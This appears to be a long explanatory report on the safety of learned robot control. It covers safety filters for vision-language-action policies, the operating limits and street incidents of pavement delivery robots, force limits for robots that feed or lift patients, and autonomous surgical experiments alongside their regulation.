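The team tested two VLAs on a real arm. The tasks were putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task, so the varied and ordinary sets were the same size. The table shows the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

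| Filter and demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter, ordinary | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter, varied paths | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, avoiding obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 0% to 90%, is between the first row and the last. The first row is a very weak baseline, because a robot that has only learned the direct path will hit anything placed on it. Comparing the last two rows with the second is fairer, and the gain is still large. The second row also shows the shift, since π0.5 closed the drawer in 45% of runs without a filter, colliding on the way, and in only 5% with one.

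Both kinds of varied data also beat ordinary data by at least 20 percentage points when obstacles were of unfamiliar size, type or position. The benefit carried over between tasks as well. When the team combined 100 obstacle-avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task with 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task, safe success on the drawer task was 65%, compared with 5% for ordinary data alone.

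Huang and colleagues then switched the filter off, which directly tests whether training alone can make a policy safe. In the sponge task with π0.5, the policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs, and the one trained to avoid obstacles in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, there were no collisions in any of these conditions. Varied demonstrations taught the policies to cope with the filter's corrections, but the policies still needed those corrections to avoid collisions reliably. The demonstrations didn't penalize safety violations, so the test doesn't show what SafeVLA's kind of training would achieve in the same task.

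In both designs, the robot learns its skill through training, and a separate filter limits what it can do. A home robot would need both filters, one to brake for a child who is about to move on and the other to steer around a chair that will stay. None of these studies combined them, and choosing which to use requires predicting whether an obstacle will move. Both filters also depend on knowing where things are, and neither accounts for what the robot is carrying.

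Training a policy with its filter switched on is an obvious next step, but the policy may learn to rely on the filter. If the filter catches every reckless movement and training scores only the outcome, the policy isn't penalized for recklessness. Developers could count the filter's corrections during training and limit them, as SafeVLA does with violations. The policy would then learn to need the filter less while the filter stays on.

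## Outdoor robots and the limits set on where they may work

Filters, monitors and safety training are meant to keep a robot safe wherever it is. A company can also set the robot's operating conditions, which are the stated places, times, weather, people and tasks for which it is approved. Engineers also call these the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars. Serve Robotics' annual report for 2025 gives types of roadway, speed range and environmental conditions as examples of these conditions.

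### How the limits are written and enforced

A useful set of operating conditions gives a permitted range for each of several measurable quantities, and the robot may work only while all of them are within range. For a pavement delivery robot, the list might look like this:

| Condition | Possible limit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped pavements within 2 km of the depot | Geofence |
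| Speed | 5 mph (2.2 m/s) | Cap in the motor controller |
| Light | Daylight only | Clock and light sensor |
| Weather | No ice, light rain at most | Forecast, cameras, wheel slip |
| Road crossings | Only at signals, when pedestrians may walk | Cameras or a remote supervisor |
| Supervision | At most ten robots per supervisor | Dispatch software holds back orders |

A geofence is a boundary on a map that software compares with the robot's measured position. If satellite positioning is off by 3 metres between tall buildings and the robot needs 1.7 metres to stop, the software has to act 4.7 metres before the boundary. Many pavements are narrower than that, so satellite positioning can keep a robot in the right neighbourhood but not off the road. To stay on the pavement, the robot has to detect the kerb with its cameras or laser scanner, and it can enter the road if that detection fails.

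A speed limit is much easier to enforce because wheel sensors measure speed directly. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a robot travelling at 5 mph stops within 1.7 metres. Serve's newest robots can reach 11 mph, and at that speed they would need 7 metres. On an icy pavement where the wheels can brake at only 0.5 m/s², a robot at 5 mph needs 5.5 metres, and it would have to slow to 2.7 mph to stop within 1.7 metres. A single speed limit therefore suits only one kind of surface.

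Weather limits have to take effect before conditions become unsafe, because robots need time to return. A robot 1.5 kilometres from its depot, travelling at 1.5 m/s, needs about 17 minutes to get back. If the operator waits until ice forms to recall the fleet, the robots will have to return over icy ground.

### What narrower conditions buy

The overall failure rate is a weighted average over conditions, $R = \sum_i p_i r_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of working hours spent in condition $i$ and $r_i$ is the failure rate in that condition. A few bad conditions can account for most of it. Suppose a robot spends 95% of its hours in easy conditions, where it has one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, and 5% on wet nights, where it has one per 200 hours. Over 10,000 working hours, it would average 0.95 dangerous failures in easy conditions and 2.5 on wet nights, for a total of 3.45.

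If the operator keeps the robot indoors on wet nights, the rate falls by 71%, to 1 per 10,000 hours, and the robot loses 5% of its working time. To reach the same rate with a better model, developers would have to make the robot 50 times as reliable on wet nights, where they also have the least data. Serve makes the related argument that fully autonomous machines take far more time and money to make safe than mostly automated ones that can call on a person, particularly for safety-critical decisions.

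The main objection is that the robot has to recognise when it has left its operating conditions. Suppose rain sometimes starts during a delivery and the robot misses it in a fifth of wet-night hours. If failures are spread evenly over wet-night hours, the failure rate rises only from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 hours, so most of the benefit remains. But a smeared lens may stop the robot from detecting pedestrians as well as rain, which would concentrate failures in the hours when it misses the rain. If those hours contain 60% of the wet-night failures, the rate is 2.6 per 10,000 hours and the reduction in failures shrinks from 71% to 26%.

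The objection is weak for limits that an operator can check without the robot's cameras, such as the date, the district or the forecast. It is much stronger for limits on ice patches, crowds or confusing traffic lights, because the robot's perception may fail to detect them.

### Learned walking on ice, grass and hidden drops

Walking robots are the clearest case of learned control outdoors, because a neural network sets the target for every leg joint. Developers usually train it in simulation, roughly as follows:

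1. The simulator generates thousands of patches of ground, such as slopes, stairs, rubble and stepping stones.
2. It varies friction, load and motor strength at random, and shoves the robot now and then.
3. When the robot copes with a patch, it moves on to a harder one.
4. A "teacher" network trains with information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact friction under each foot.
5. A "student" network learns to reproduce the teacher's movements from what a real robot can measure, mainly joint angles, body tilt and perhaps an imperfect map of the ground. It has to infer a slippery floor from how the feet have just moved.

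Ice can fall outside the range of friction that developers chose for training. A foot holds on a slope only if the tangent of the slope's angle is no greater than the coefficient of friction. At a coefficient of 0.3, the foot holds on slopes of up to 17 degrees, but at 0.05, a plausible value for wet ice, it holds only up to 3 degrees. Developers can add lower values to the training, but the robot then has to walk cautiously everywhere or recognise ice only after at least one foot has slipped.

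Deep vegetation causes a different error. A laser scanner measures the top of the grass, so the map shows solid ground where the foot will sink. Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained the network on deliberately faulty maps, so that it learned to rely on touch when the map didn't match what the robot sensed through its feet. In results published in 2022, their four-legged robot ANYmal climbed 120 metres on a mountain path in 31 minutes without falling, four minutes faster than the time estimated for human hikers.

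A ditch hidden under grass is harder to detect because from above it can look the same as grass on firm soil. A foot that drops freely into a hole 20 centimetres deep reaches the bottom after 0.2 seconds, so a policy running at 50 outputs a second has about ten chances to shift the robot's weight. If the hole is deeper than the leg can reach, no correction helps. A policy that has learned to discount the map may also discount a real edge that the map shows.

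Outdoor falls can have causes other than terrain. In 2021, Oregon State University's two-legged robot Cassie, which also had a learned controller, ran 5 kilometres in just over 53 minutes, including about six and a half minutes lost to two falls. An overheated computer caused one fall, and turning too fast caused the other. Limiting Cassie's speed in turns would have prevented the latter, but training on more simulated terrain would not have prevented the fall caused by overheating. These trials are several years old, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often today's robots fall.

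Engineers also combine learned walking policies with model-based controllers, which use equations of motion to calculate where each foot should go. These controllers are precise on stepping stones but can fail when the map or the assumed friction is wrong. Fabian Jenelten and colleagues, also at ETH Zurich, used a model-based planner to choose the footholds and a learned policy to carry out the steps, so that the policy could recover from slips the plan did not account for.

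For falls that happen anyway, developers can train a separate recovery policy from random fallen poses and have the robot switch to it when its body tilts too far. This resembles the Simplex architecture but lacks its guarantee, because nobody has verified the recovery policy either. A robot thrashing its legs to get up could also hit someone who has come to help.

A typical walking policy only follows a commanded speed and direction. It receives no information about whether the route is permitted, so another component has to enforce the operating conditions, as the safety filter did in trials of CORE on a four-legged robot.

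### A tractor in a closed field

Farms allow stricter operating conditions than pavements because one person controls the field. When John Deere introduced its autonomous tractor in January 2022, the farmer was to drive it to the field, set it up and start it from a phone. The tractor continuously checked its position against a geofence, with an accuracy of under an inch (2.5 centimetres). This accuracy is possible under an open sky with correction signals, but not between tall buildings.

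The tractor used learned perception rather than a learned policy. Six pairs of cameras covered its surroundings, and a neural network classified every pixel in about 100 milliseconds to detect obstacles in the tractor's path. Satellite guidance kept the tractor on its planned lines. If the network found an obstacle, the tractor stopped and the farmer could look at the images remotely.

At 2.2 m/s, the tractor moves 22 centimetres while the network processes an image, which is small compared with the distance a heavy machine needs to stop. The geofence keeps the tractor in the field but does not ensure that the field is empty, so if a child is lying in tall crops, only the network can prevent an accident. Stopping is a good fallback because a stationary tractor in a closed field blocks nobody.

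### Who drives a delivery robot?

Pavement robots don't work in closed fields, and they have no harmless place to stop. Some drive themselves more than others. Serve's annual report lists neural networks that identify pavements, junctions, traffic signals, obstacles and people, and that predict how others will move. It doesn't list a learned policy that steers, so Serve's robots are better evidence about learned perception than about learned control.

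Serve Robotics describes its robots as "Level 4", meaning they can drive without a person watching while within their operating conditions. One supervisor can therefore look after several deliveries and help at road crossings or when a robot is stuck. According to the company, the robots cross only at controlled junctions on a "walk" signal, and a robot brakes by itself if a supervisor's command would cause a collision. If the power or the computer fails, a mechanical brake stops the robot. Stopping is sensible on a pavement, but on a crossing it would leave the robot in the path of traffic until someone fetched it.

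Coco Robotics, Serve's competitor in Chicago, relies more on people. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* describes a human "pilot" who guides the robot using five cameras, while Coco collects the video to develop a model for autonomous navigation. Collisions involving Coco's robots may be the fault of a remote driver rather than a neural network. Starship Technologies, an older operator, says its robots are 99% autonomous and have made over ten million deliveries, according to IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026). This percentage is hard to interpret for safety because the remaining 1% may include most of the road crossings.

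### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The bus hit the robot, but none of the reported injuries came from contact with the robot, so a softer or lighter body would not have prevented them.

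Starship attributed the error to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The company's operations chief, Pepe Aaviksoo, also said that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly, IT之家 reports. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that "exceptional situations do occur". Starship has made over ten million deliveries, so a situation that arises once in a million deliveries would already have arisen about ten times.

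The accident is a good test of the objection to operating conditions. The company allowed the robot to drive at that junction, so a geofence would not have stopped it. The rule about crossing on green was sound, but enforcing it depended on the same perception that failed. Limits set by clock time might not have helped either, because Estonia had put its clocks back the day before. At 6 p.m. it was more than an hour after sunset, whereas at the same time on the previous Friday the sun had only just set. A robot with unchanged working hours would suddenly have been driving in the dark during rush hour.

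To rely on checking the traffic instead of the signal, the robot would have to see that the road was empty for 93 metres, because a 10-metre crossing takes 6.7 seconds at 1.5 m/s and a bus at 50 km/h covers 93 metres in that time. It would have to do this at night, perhaps past parked cars, with cameras well below an adult's eye level. It could at least refuse to start when it detects an approaching vehicle that isn't slowing down, even if the light appears green. This second check would be useful because it would fail in different situations from reading the signal.

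After the accident, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This restriction is quick to impose and almost certain to work at that junction. It doesn't protect people at other crossings with a bright advertisement behind the signal, unless the company also searches its maps for those locations or has a person confirm every crossing after dark.

Accounts differ on what the robot did after the collision. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reports that it left before the police arrived, which the bus company said may be an offence. According to The Machine Record, Starship replied that its telemetry showed the robot waiting for several minutes in a safe place off the road. Clearing the road and remaining at the scene can conflict, so operators need to decide in advance what a robot does after a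 collision.

### Blocked pavements and personal injuries

A stationary robot can be an obstacle. If a robot 60 centimetres wide stops in the middle of a pavement 1.8 metres wide, it leaves 60 centimetres on each side, too little for a wheelchair, which needs about 90. If it stopped at the edge, it would leave 1.2 metres. A robot that brakes on its path whenever it is uncertain can therefore satisfy its collision filter and still force a wheelchair user into the road.

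CBS News reports that more than 800 Chicago residents signed a petition to pause the city's robot trial. The most common complaint was obstruction, including robots that stopped in the middle of pavements or crossings, and the responses mentioned people with wheelchairs, walkers and crutches. One man needed stitches after he stumbled over a robot and its visibility flag hit his eyelid. A risk assessment that considered only the robot's speed would have missed the hazard from the flag.

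A single fault can also cause many robots in a fleet to block a pavement. On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots bunched up in Chicago because an error rerouted them simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Each robot might have been within its own limits on speed and location, so a fleet's operating conditions also need a limit on how many robots may share a stretch of pavement.

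Wilkins reports that a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship, alleging that a robot knocked her down and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) quotes a New Jersey cyclist who says he plans to sue over an alleged collision with a robot. If the Arizona woman's account is accurate, the robot lacked a basic fallback of staying still after hitting something until a person has looked at the scene.

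Some bystanders obstruct robots on purpose. Sottile (2026) reports in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* that Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor in Philadelphia, repeatedly stood in front of delivery robots and was arrested. A robot that waits for pedestrians to move needs a way to give up waiting, preferably without edging towards them.

Serve Robotics stated in its annual report that it had not experienced "material safety incidents". It may not count minor injuries as "material", and it has a commercial interest in how people read its record. The complaints are skewed the other way, because a petition attracts people who have had bad experiences. Without the number of kilometres driven, nobody can calculate an injury rate from them.

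### Permits, caps and bans

Cities also set operating conditions, and their priorities may differ from a company's. Besides where a robot can drive, a city has to consider whether pedestrians should have to make room for it. In 2022, Chicago's council approved a trial that confined robots to pavements and crosswalks within a small radius of restaurants and grocery stores, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. Coco received its licence in November 2024, and Serve started in September 2025. Both companies told CBS News that their robots can't exceed 5 mph. The permit requires them to report injuries.

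By March 2026, about 100 sidewalk robots were operating in Chicago, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). Daniel La Spata, the alderman of the 1st Ward, refused to let the companies expand to the whole ward, but the robots may continue in the parts they already served. In a survey of the ward, 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with the expansion (WBEZ, 2026). People with strong views are more likely to answer such surveys, but La Spata didn't need proof that the robots were dangerous to refuse the expansion.

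Other places have chosen differently. Toronto banned delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes in 2021, and San Francisco restricts them. Culver City, California, approved a one-year trial on 10 August 2026, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026). In Britain, the walking charity Living Streets called for a ban in October as trials spread to more cities, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). Serve says more than 25 American states have laws that explicitly permit the robots.

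A ban is the only one of these limits that doesn't depend on the robot's perception, but it gives up any benefit from replacing car trips. Serve argues that cars pose a much greater risk of serious injury because they carry far more kinetic energy. The energy comparison is correct, but whether streets become safer depends on how many car trips the robots replace and whether the remaining risk moves from the road to people on the pavement, who gain little from the deliveries.

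Chicago's trial ends in May 2027 unless the council extends it. The petitioners want the city to publish its findings on safety and accessibility before then and hold a public hearing on them. Injury reports alone would leave out cases such as a wheelchair user having to turn back. To judge the trial, the council would also need to know how far the robots drove, how many times they blocked a pavement and how long each blockage lasted.

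## Robots that must touch patients

A pavement robot can treat any contact with a person as a failure, but a robot that feeds, washes, lifts or operates on patients has to touch them. If its safe set contained only states at least 30 centimetres from anyone, it could not hold a mug to a patient's lips.

Patients may also be less able to protect themselves from unsafe contact. A healthy adult who feels a robot arm pressing on them steps back, but someone with a spinal cord injury may be unable to move, a person with dementia may not understand what the arm is doing, and a patient under anaesthetic doesn't react. Patients' needs also vary. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) used a robot to feed 13 people. One could barely open his mouth, one could bite only with the left molars, and one had spasms that threw her towards the utensil.

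### A safe set that includes contact

For these tasks, engineers can define the safe set by how the robot touches each part of the body instead of whether it does. For a body region $r$, the conditions are

$$F \le F_{\max}(r), \qquad v \le v_{\max}(r), \qquad d \le d_{\max}(r),$$

where $F$ is the contact force, $v$ the robot's speed relative to the body and $d$ how deep the tool has gone. A washing robot may press lightly on a patient's back, but the force limit for a fresh wound is zero. Depth needs its own limit because a spoon can slide towards the throat without meeting much resistance.

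Force limits for patients can be far stricter than those for factory workers. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a feeding arm that aborts its movement at 1 newton when approaching the face. The sustained limit for a healthy adult's face is 65 newtons. The arm's threshold is 4 newtons for most other movements and about 50 while the fork is stabbing food.

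As with distance, the robot has to start stopping before it reaches the limit. Suppose a spoon touches a lip that pushes back with 1 newton per millimetre, so its stiffness $k$ is 1,000 newtons per metre. The arm reacts after $\tau = 0.02$ seconds and brakes at $a = 2$ m/s². The margin that would remain after an emergency stop is

$$h = F_{\max} - F - k\left(v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right).$$

At 5 centimetres per second, the spoon travels another 1.6 millimetres after first contact, and the force reaches 1.6 newtons. To keep the force within 1 newton, the spoon must approach at no more than about 3.5 centimetres per second. A tooth is much stiffer than a lip, so the speed limit depends on what the spoon hits first.

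A fork can injure someone even when the robot's force is limited, because its tines concentrate the force as a knife's edge does. The only sensible limit for the eyes is no contact.

### An arm that yields like a spring

An arm under ordinary position control pushes harder and harder until it reaches its target. Force control instead adjusts the movement until a sensor measures a chosen force, which suits a sponge that has to follow the curve of a patient's back. Impedance control makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

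$$F = K(x_{\text{target}} - x) - D\,\dot x .$$

Here $x$ is the arm's position, $\dot x$ its speed, $K$ the stiffness of the virtual spring and $D$ the strength of the damper. The policy still sets the target, but the controller determines how hard the arm pushes to reach it.

Suppose the policy wrongly puts the spoon's target 3 centimetres beyond the roof of the patient's mouth. The roof barely gives, so an arm with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre pushes with $2{,}000 \times 0.03 = 60$ newtons, just within the limit for a healthy adult's face. An arm with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre pushes with 3 newtons. If the controller keeps the target within 1 centimetre of the spoon, this softer arm's spring force can't exceed 1 newton, however wrong the policy is.

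The softness makes feeding slow. If the moving parts have an effective mass of 2 kg, the damping that just prevents the arm from oscillating is $2\sqrt{Km} \approx 28$ newton-seconds per metre. With that damping, a spring force of 1 newton moves the arm at no more than 3.5 centimetres per second.

A spasm is harder to absorb. If the patient's head jerks forward by 5 centimetres at half a metre per second, an arm that holds its position with the higher stiffness pushes back with 100 newtons. Freezing is therefore a dangerous fallback once the spoon is in the mouth. The soft arm pushes back much less, but its damper alone still resists with 14 newtons, and the head must also accelerate 2 kg of arm. To yield properly, the controller has to reduce the damping or actively move the spoon with the head.

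Impedance control also doesn't stop a spoon from moving gently towards the wrong place. A spoon heading for the patient's eye meets no resistance until it touches the eye, so the robot still has to track the face.

### Feeding: spasms, coughs and slippery food

Many feeding robots stop in front of the mouth and wait for the person to lean forward. Nine of the 13 people in the trial by Jenamani and colleagues couldn't do that, so the robot had to put the food inside their mouths. Two cameras on its wrist, one above the utensil and one below, track the mouth 5 to 10 times a second. The robot follows if the person turns away, pauses if they start to speak, and retracts if their head jerks forward before the utensil is in the mouth.

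A feeding robot should react differently to different kinds of contact inside the mouth. A classifier uses camera images and a force sensor to distinguish an accidental bump, a tongue guiding the utensil, a spasm and a bite. After a bite, the robot withdraws. During a spasm or when the tongue is guiding the utensil, it switches to a controller that minimises contact force, so the utensil moves with the person.

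Jenamani and colleagues compared this with simpler reactions in a test with 14 people who had no mobility limitations and acted out the movements. Participants were least satisfied with a robot that withdrew at every contact. During a simulated spasm, a robot that kept moving towards its target pressed significantly harder than those that yielded. The robot was given the correct classification of each contact, so the results show the value of reacting correctly once the contact has been recognised.

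Recognition was less reliable. The classifier learned from 3,072 staged contacts with six people, none of them disabled. Its F1 score was 0.87 on a person absent from its training data, but only 0.72 on recordings from the less controlled 14-person test. About ten examples of each contact type per person raised this to 0.77. The classifier also needs a tenth of a second of data, during which a head moving at half a metre per second travels 5 centimetres. The arm therefore has to be soft before the classifier identifies the contact.

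Still, the 13 care recipients rated the system as safe and comfortable. They tried it only briefly, and Jenamani and colleagues call for longer studies. Researchers can't stage dangerous contacts with patients, so *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (2025) presents a simulated mouth, with soft tissue and a moving jaw, where they can measure spoon forces first.

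The person eating also needs control over the robot, because meals get disrupted. Nanavati and colleagues list coughing, partial bites, food falling off the fork and conversations among the disruptions. Their robot stops outside the mouth, and users can pause it, send it back or steer it themselves through a web app. But people who operate the app by voice or with a mouth joystick can't do so while chewing. There is also an emergency button within the user's reach, and a watchdog program stops the arm if half a second passes without an "all clear" signal.

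Six disabled people used this robot to eat a meal in an office, conference room or cafeteria. It picked up food in 65–88% of attempts, depending on the user, and brought it to a suitable place in 94% of attempts for one person and 100% for the others. Researchers had to step in 24 times across the six meals. A typical bite took between 1 minute and almost 2½ minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

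One of the six then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. In six of those meals, it delivered roughly 80% or more of the bites without being steered. Reflections on his forehead once made the software detect nonexistent faces, and a caregiver fixed this by putting a cap on him. When face detection was unreliable, he didn't want the fork moving towards his eyes by itself. He changed the arm's waiting position so that turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, and he controlled that movement himself.

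Unfamiliar food mostly caused missed bites. The robot picked up a caregiver's carrots but not her courgettes, which were too soft or too small. It also couldn't handle ramen. Users can point out any food on the camera image, so the robot doesn't need to recognise it by name. The more serious hazard is a piece too large to swallow, which a force sensor can't detect. In these trials, people cut the food beforehand.

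False alarms are a problem near the mouth too. *WAFFLE* (2025) predicts from wearable sensors when someone wants the next bite. People opened their mouths as the food approached, which made the robot stop. For the final test, with two disabled people at home, the developers had the robot complete its movement once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This avoids irritating stops, but other safeguards must stop the robot if the person coughs after that point, because the timing model no longer can.

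FEAST is a feeding robot that lets people change its behaviour in ordinary language. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), its developers consulted 21 disabled people and later ran a five-day home trial with two users. A language model turns users' requests into changes to the robot's program. "Feed me faster" is a reasonable request, but the model shouldn't be able to change the force limits to fulfil it.

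### Lifting patients and carrying supplies

A robot that lifts patients needs a minimum force as well as a maximum. Holding a 70 kg patient takes 687 newtons, nearly five times the limit for sustained force on a healthy adult's chest, so the robot has to spread the load over a large area of skin. If it drops the patient from 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 550 joules, so cutting the power is safe only if brakes keep the arms up.

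A soft spring would be dangerous in a robot that lifts patients. Even with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the arms would sag by 34 centimetres under the patient's weight. The controller can add an upward force to compensate, but if its estimate of the patient's weight is 10 kg too low, the arms would still sag by 5 centimetres. With the feeding arm's stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the same error would lower the patient by almost a metre. A lifting robot should be stiff vertically and yield sideways. In 2015, the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented Robear, a research prototype of a lifting robot with rubber touch sensors and joints that give way when pushed.

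Hospital delivery robots don't need to touch anyone, but an unsteady patient might lean on a parked one. The patient could fall if the robot then drives off, or if it rolls away because it is built to yield when pushed. There are far fewer published results on such falls than on robot-assisted feeding.

A stopped robot can also block a corridor. If the corridor is 2.4 metres wide and the robot is 60 centimetres wide, there is room for one hospital bed to get past, but not for two beds, each a metre wide, to pass each other. A robot that stops whenever it is uncertain should at least pull over to the wall, and staff must be able to push it aside by hand.

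Whether such a robot reduces work depends on how often it needs help. If it makes 40 trips a day and saves five minutes on each, it saves 200 minutes. If one trip in five needs four minutes of help, staff lose 32 of those minutes. That still leaves 168 minutes saved, but the robot may save a porter's time while interrupting a nurse who is preparing medicines.

The home feeding trial gives some direct evidence about the burden on caregivers. An occupational therapist judged that the robot changed its user's status from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning a caregiver only had to be on standby. One caregiver did the laundry while he ate. But someone still had to prepare the food and set up the robot, and on rushed mornings the caregivers preferred to feed him themselves.

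### Surgery on dead tissue, live animals and patients

The best-known experiment with a learned surgical policy is *SRT-H* (2025), from Johns Hopkins University. A robot completed the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, without human intervention. None of the eight were in its training data.

The system has two layers. The upper layer processes the camera images and outputs an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower layer turns the instruction into movements. The training data consisted of about 18,000 demonstrations. In some, people deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

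Recovery matters because the procedure is long. *ImitateCholec*, the dataset paper, divides the procedure into 17 tasks. If each task succeeded 99% of the time and no error could be corrected, only 84% of procedures would succeed. In one test, the upper layer corrected the clip applier when it was about to close on both tubes instead of one, but no instruction can undo cutting the wrong tube.

These gallbladders were outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with the animal's breathing. The policy performed well when the researchers imitated blood with red dye, but dye doesn't keep flowing as blood does from a cut artery. With only eight successes, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

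A learned policy has since removed the appendix from live rabbits, as Yee, Oh and colleagues reported in September 2026 in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits, and ran the resulting policy on four others. It completed the operation in three. In the fourth, a safeguard against overextended joints stopped an arm at the handover, before the policy had moved it, and a surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

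The policy performed only part of the operation. The surgeon placed the instruments and then handed over control for 15 to 34 seconds, during which the policy grasped and lifted the appendix and cut it with a high-frequency electric current. The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the policy which phase it was in. A network was supposed to identify the phase from the video, but with the endoscope used on the live rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, an ordinary case of distribution shift. In simulation, using a learned phase predictor instead of the correct phase reduced successful approaches from 81% to 25%.

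Several fixed limits surrounded the policy:

- The controller capped the instruments at 50 millimetres per second, although the surgeon had sometimes moved at 110.
- Keyhole instruments pivot where they enter the body, and sideways movement there can tear tissue. The robot would abort at a deviation of 5 millimetres. Under the policy it never exceeded 0.84, and every larger deviation that day occurred while a person was steering.
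- The cutting current needed five conditions at once: a strong enough request, two requests in a row, closed jaws, an armed system and the operator's permission.

These checks are simple enough to test separately from the network. The jaws were closed in all 108 recorded moments of cutting under the policy, but the checks don't establish that the jaws were holding the right tissue.

Yee and colleagues also found that the common practice of choosing a policy by its error on held-out demonstrations can favour an unsafe one. As they let training change more of the vision network, the policy's error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs with excessive strain at the entry point rose from 6% to 69%. They therefore chose the design by running 31 candidates in simulation.

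Other recent work on live animals did not use a learned policy in this way. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) describes surgeons steering humanoids to remove a gallbladder from a live pig. Yee and colleagues cite earlier autonomous suturing in live animals that relied on engineered planning and markers on the tissue.

Surgeons were still in control of surgical robots in hospitals as of September, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, meaning no autonomy. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review of studies up to March 2026, found fragmented evidence and few clinical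 studies.

### What incident reports can and cannot tell

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database, MAUDE, of incidents with medical devices. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report when a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

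*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) is the largest analysis and covers 2000 to 2013. According to a later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, the analysis found 10,624 reports from an estimated 1.75 million operations, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007 on, there were about 83 reported deaths or injuries per 100,000 operations. Pieces of burnt or broken instruments falling into the patient made up 14.7% of reports, unintended instrument movements or activation 8.6%, and software or system errors 5%.

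Rates are harder to calculate from more recent collections of reports. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 on the most widely used surgical robot, of which 2,084 involved harm. In one case, a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, which is not really a robot failure. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 546 events in reports from 2017 to 2021 on robot-assisted hip replacements, and 56% were hardware failures during surgery (*Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*).

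A report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, many incidents probably go unreported, and the database doesn't record how many operations went well. Almost all of these machines were under a surgeon's control or guidance, so the data are almost no help in estimating how often a learned policy would injure someone. They are still useful because a learned policy would run on similar hardware and would have to cope with a broken instrument or a failed camera in the middle of a cut, as surgeons do now.

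### Approving a device that keeps changing

Whether medical-device rules apply depends largely on what the manufacturer says the robot is for. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers products intended to compensate for a disability, so it applies to an arm sold to feed paralysed people. General rules and service-robot standards apply instead to the same arm sold to hand out snacks, and to a robot that only delivers linen.

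In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the FDA's clearance or approval before selling a higher-risk device, and a significant change can require a new application. This is a poor fit for learned policies, which developers may want to retrain every few months. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) therefore lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes with the original application. The plan must describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Some modifications still need a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

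A company could plan in advance to retrain the rabbit experiment's phase predictor for new endoscopes and set the accuracy the retrained version must reach before release. Letting the predictor replace the surgeon's keypress would probably need a new application, because it changes who makes a clinical decision. A policy that altered its own weights after every patient would be hard to fit into any such plan, because nobody could test the new version before its next operation.

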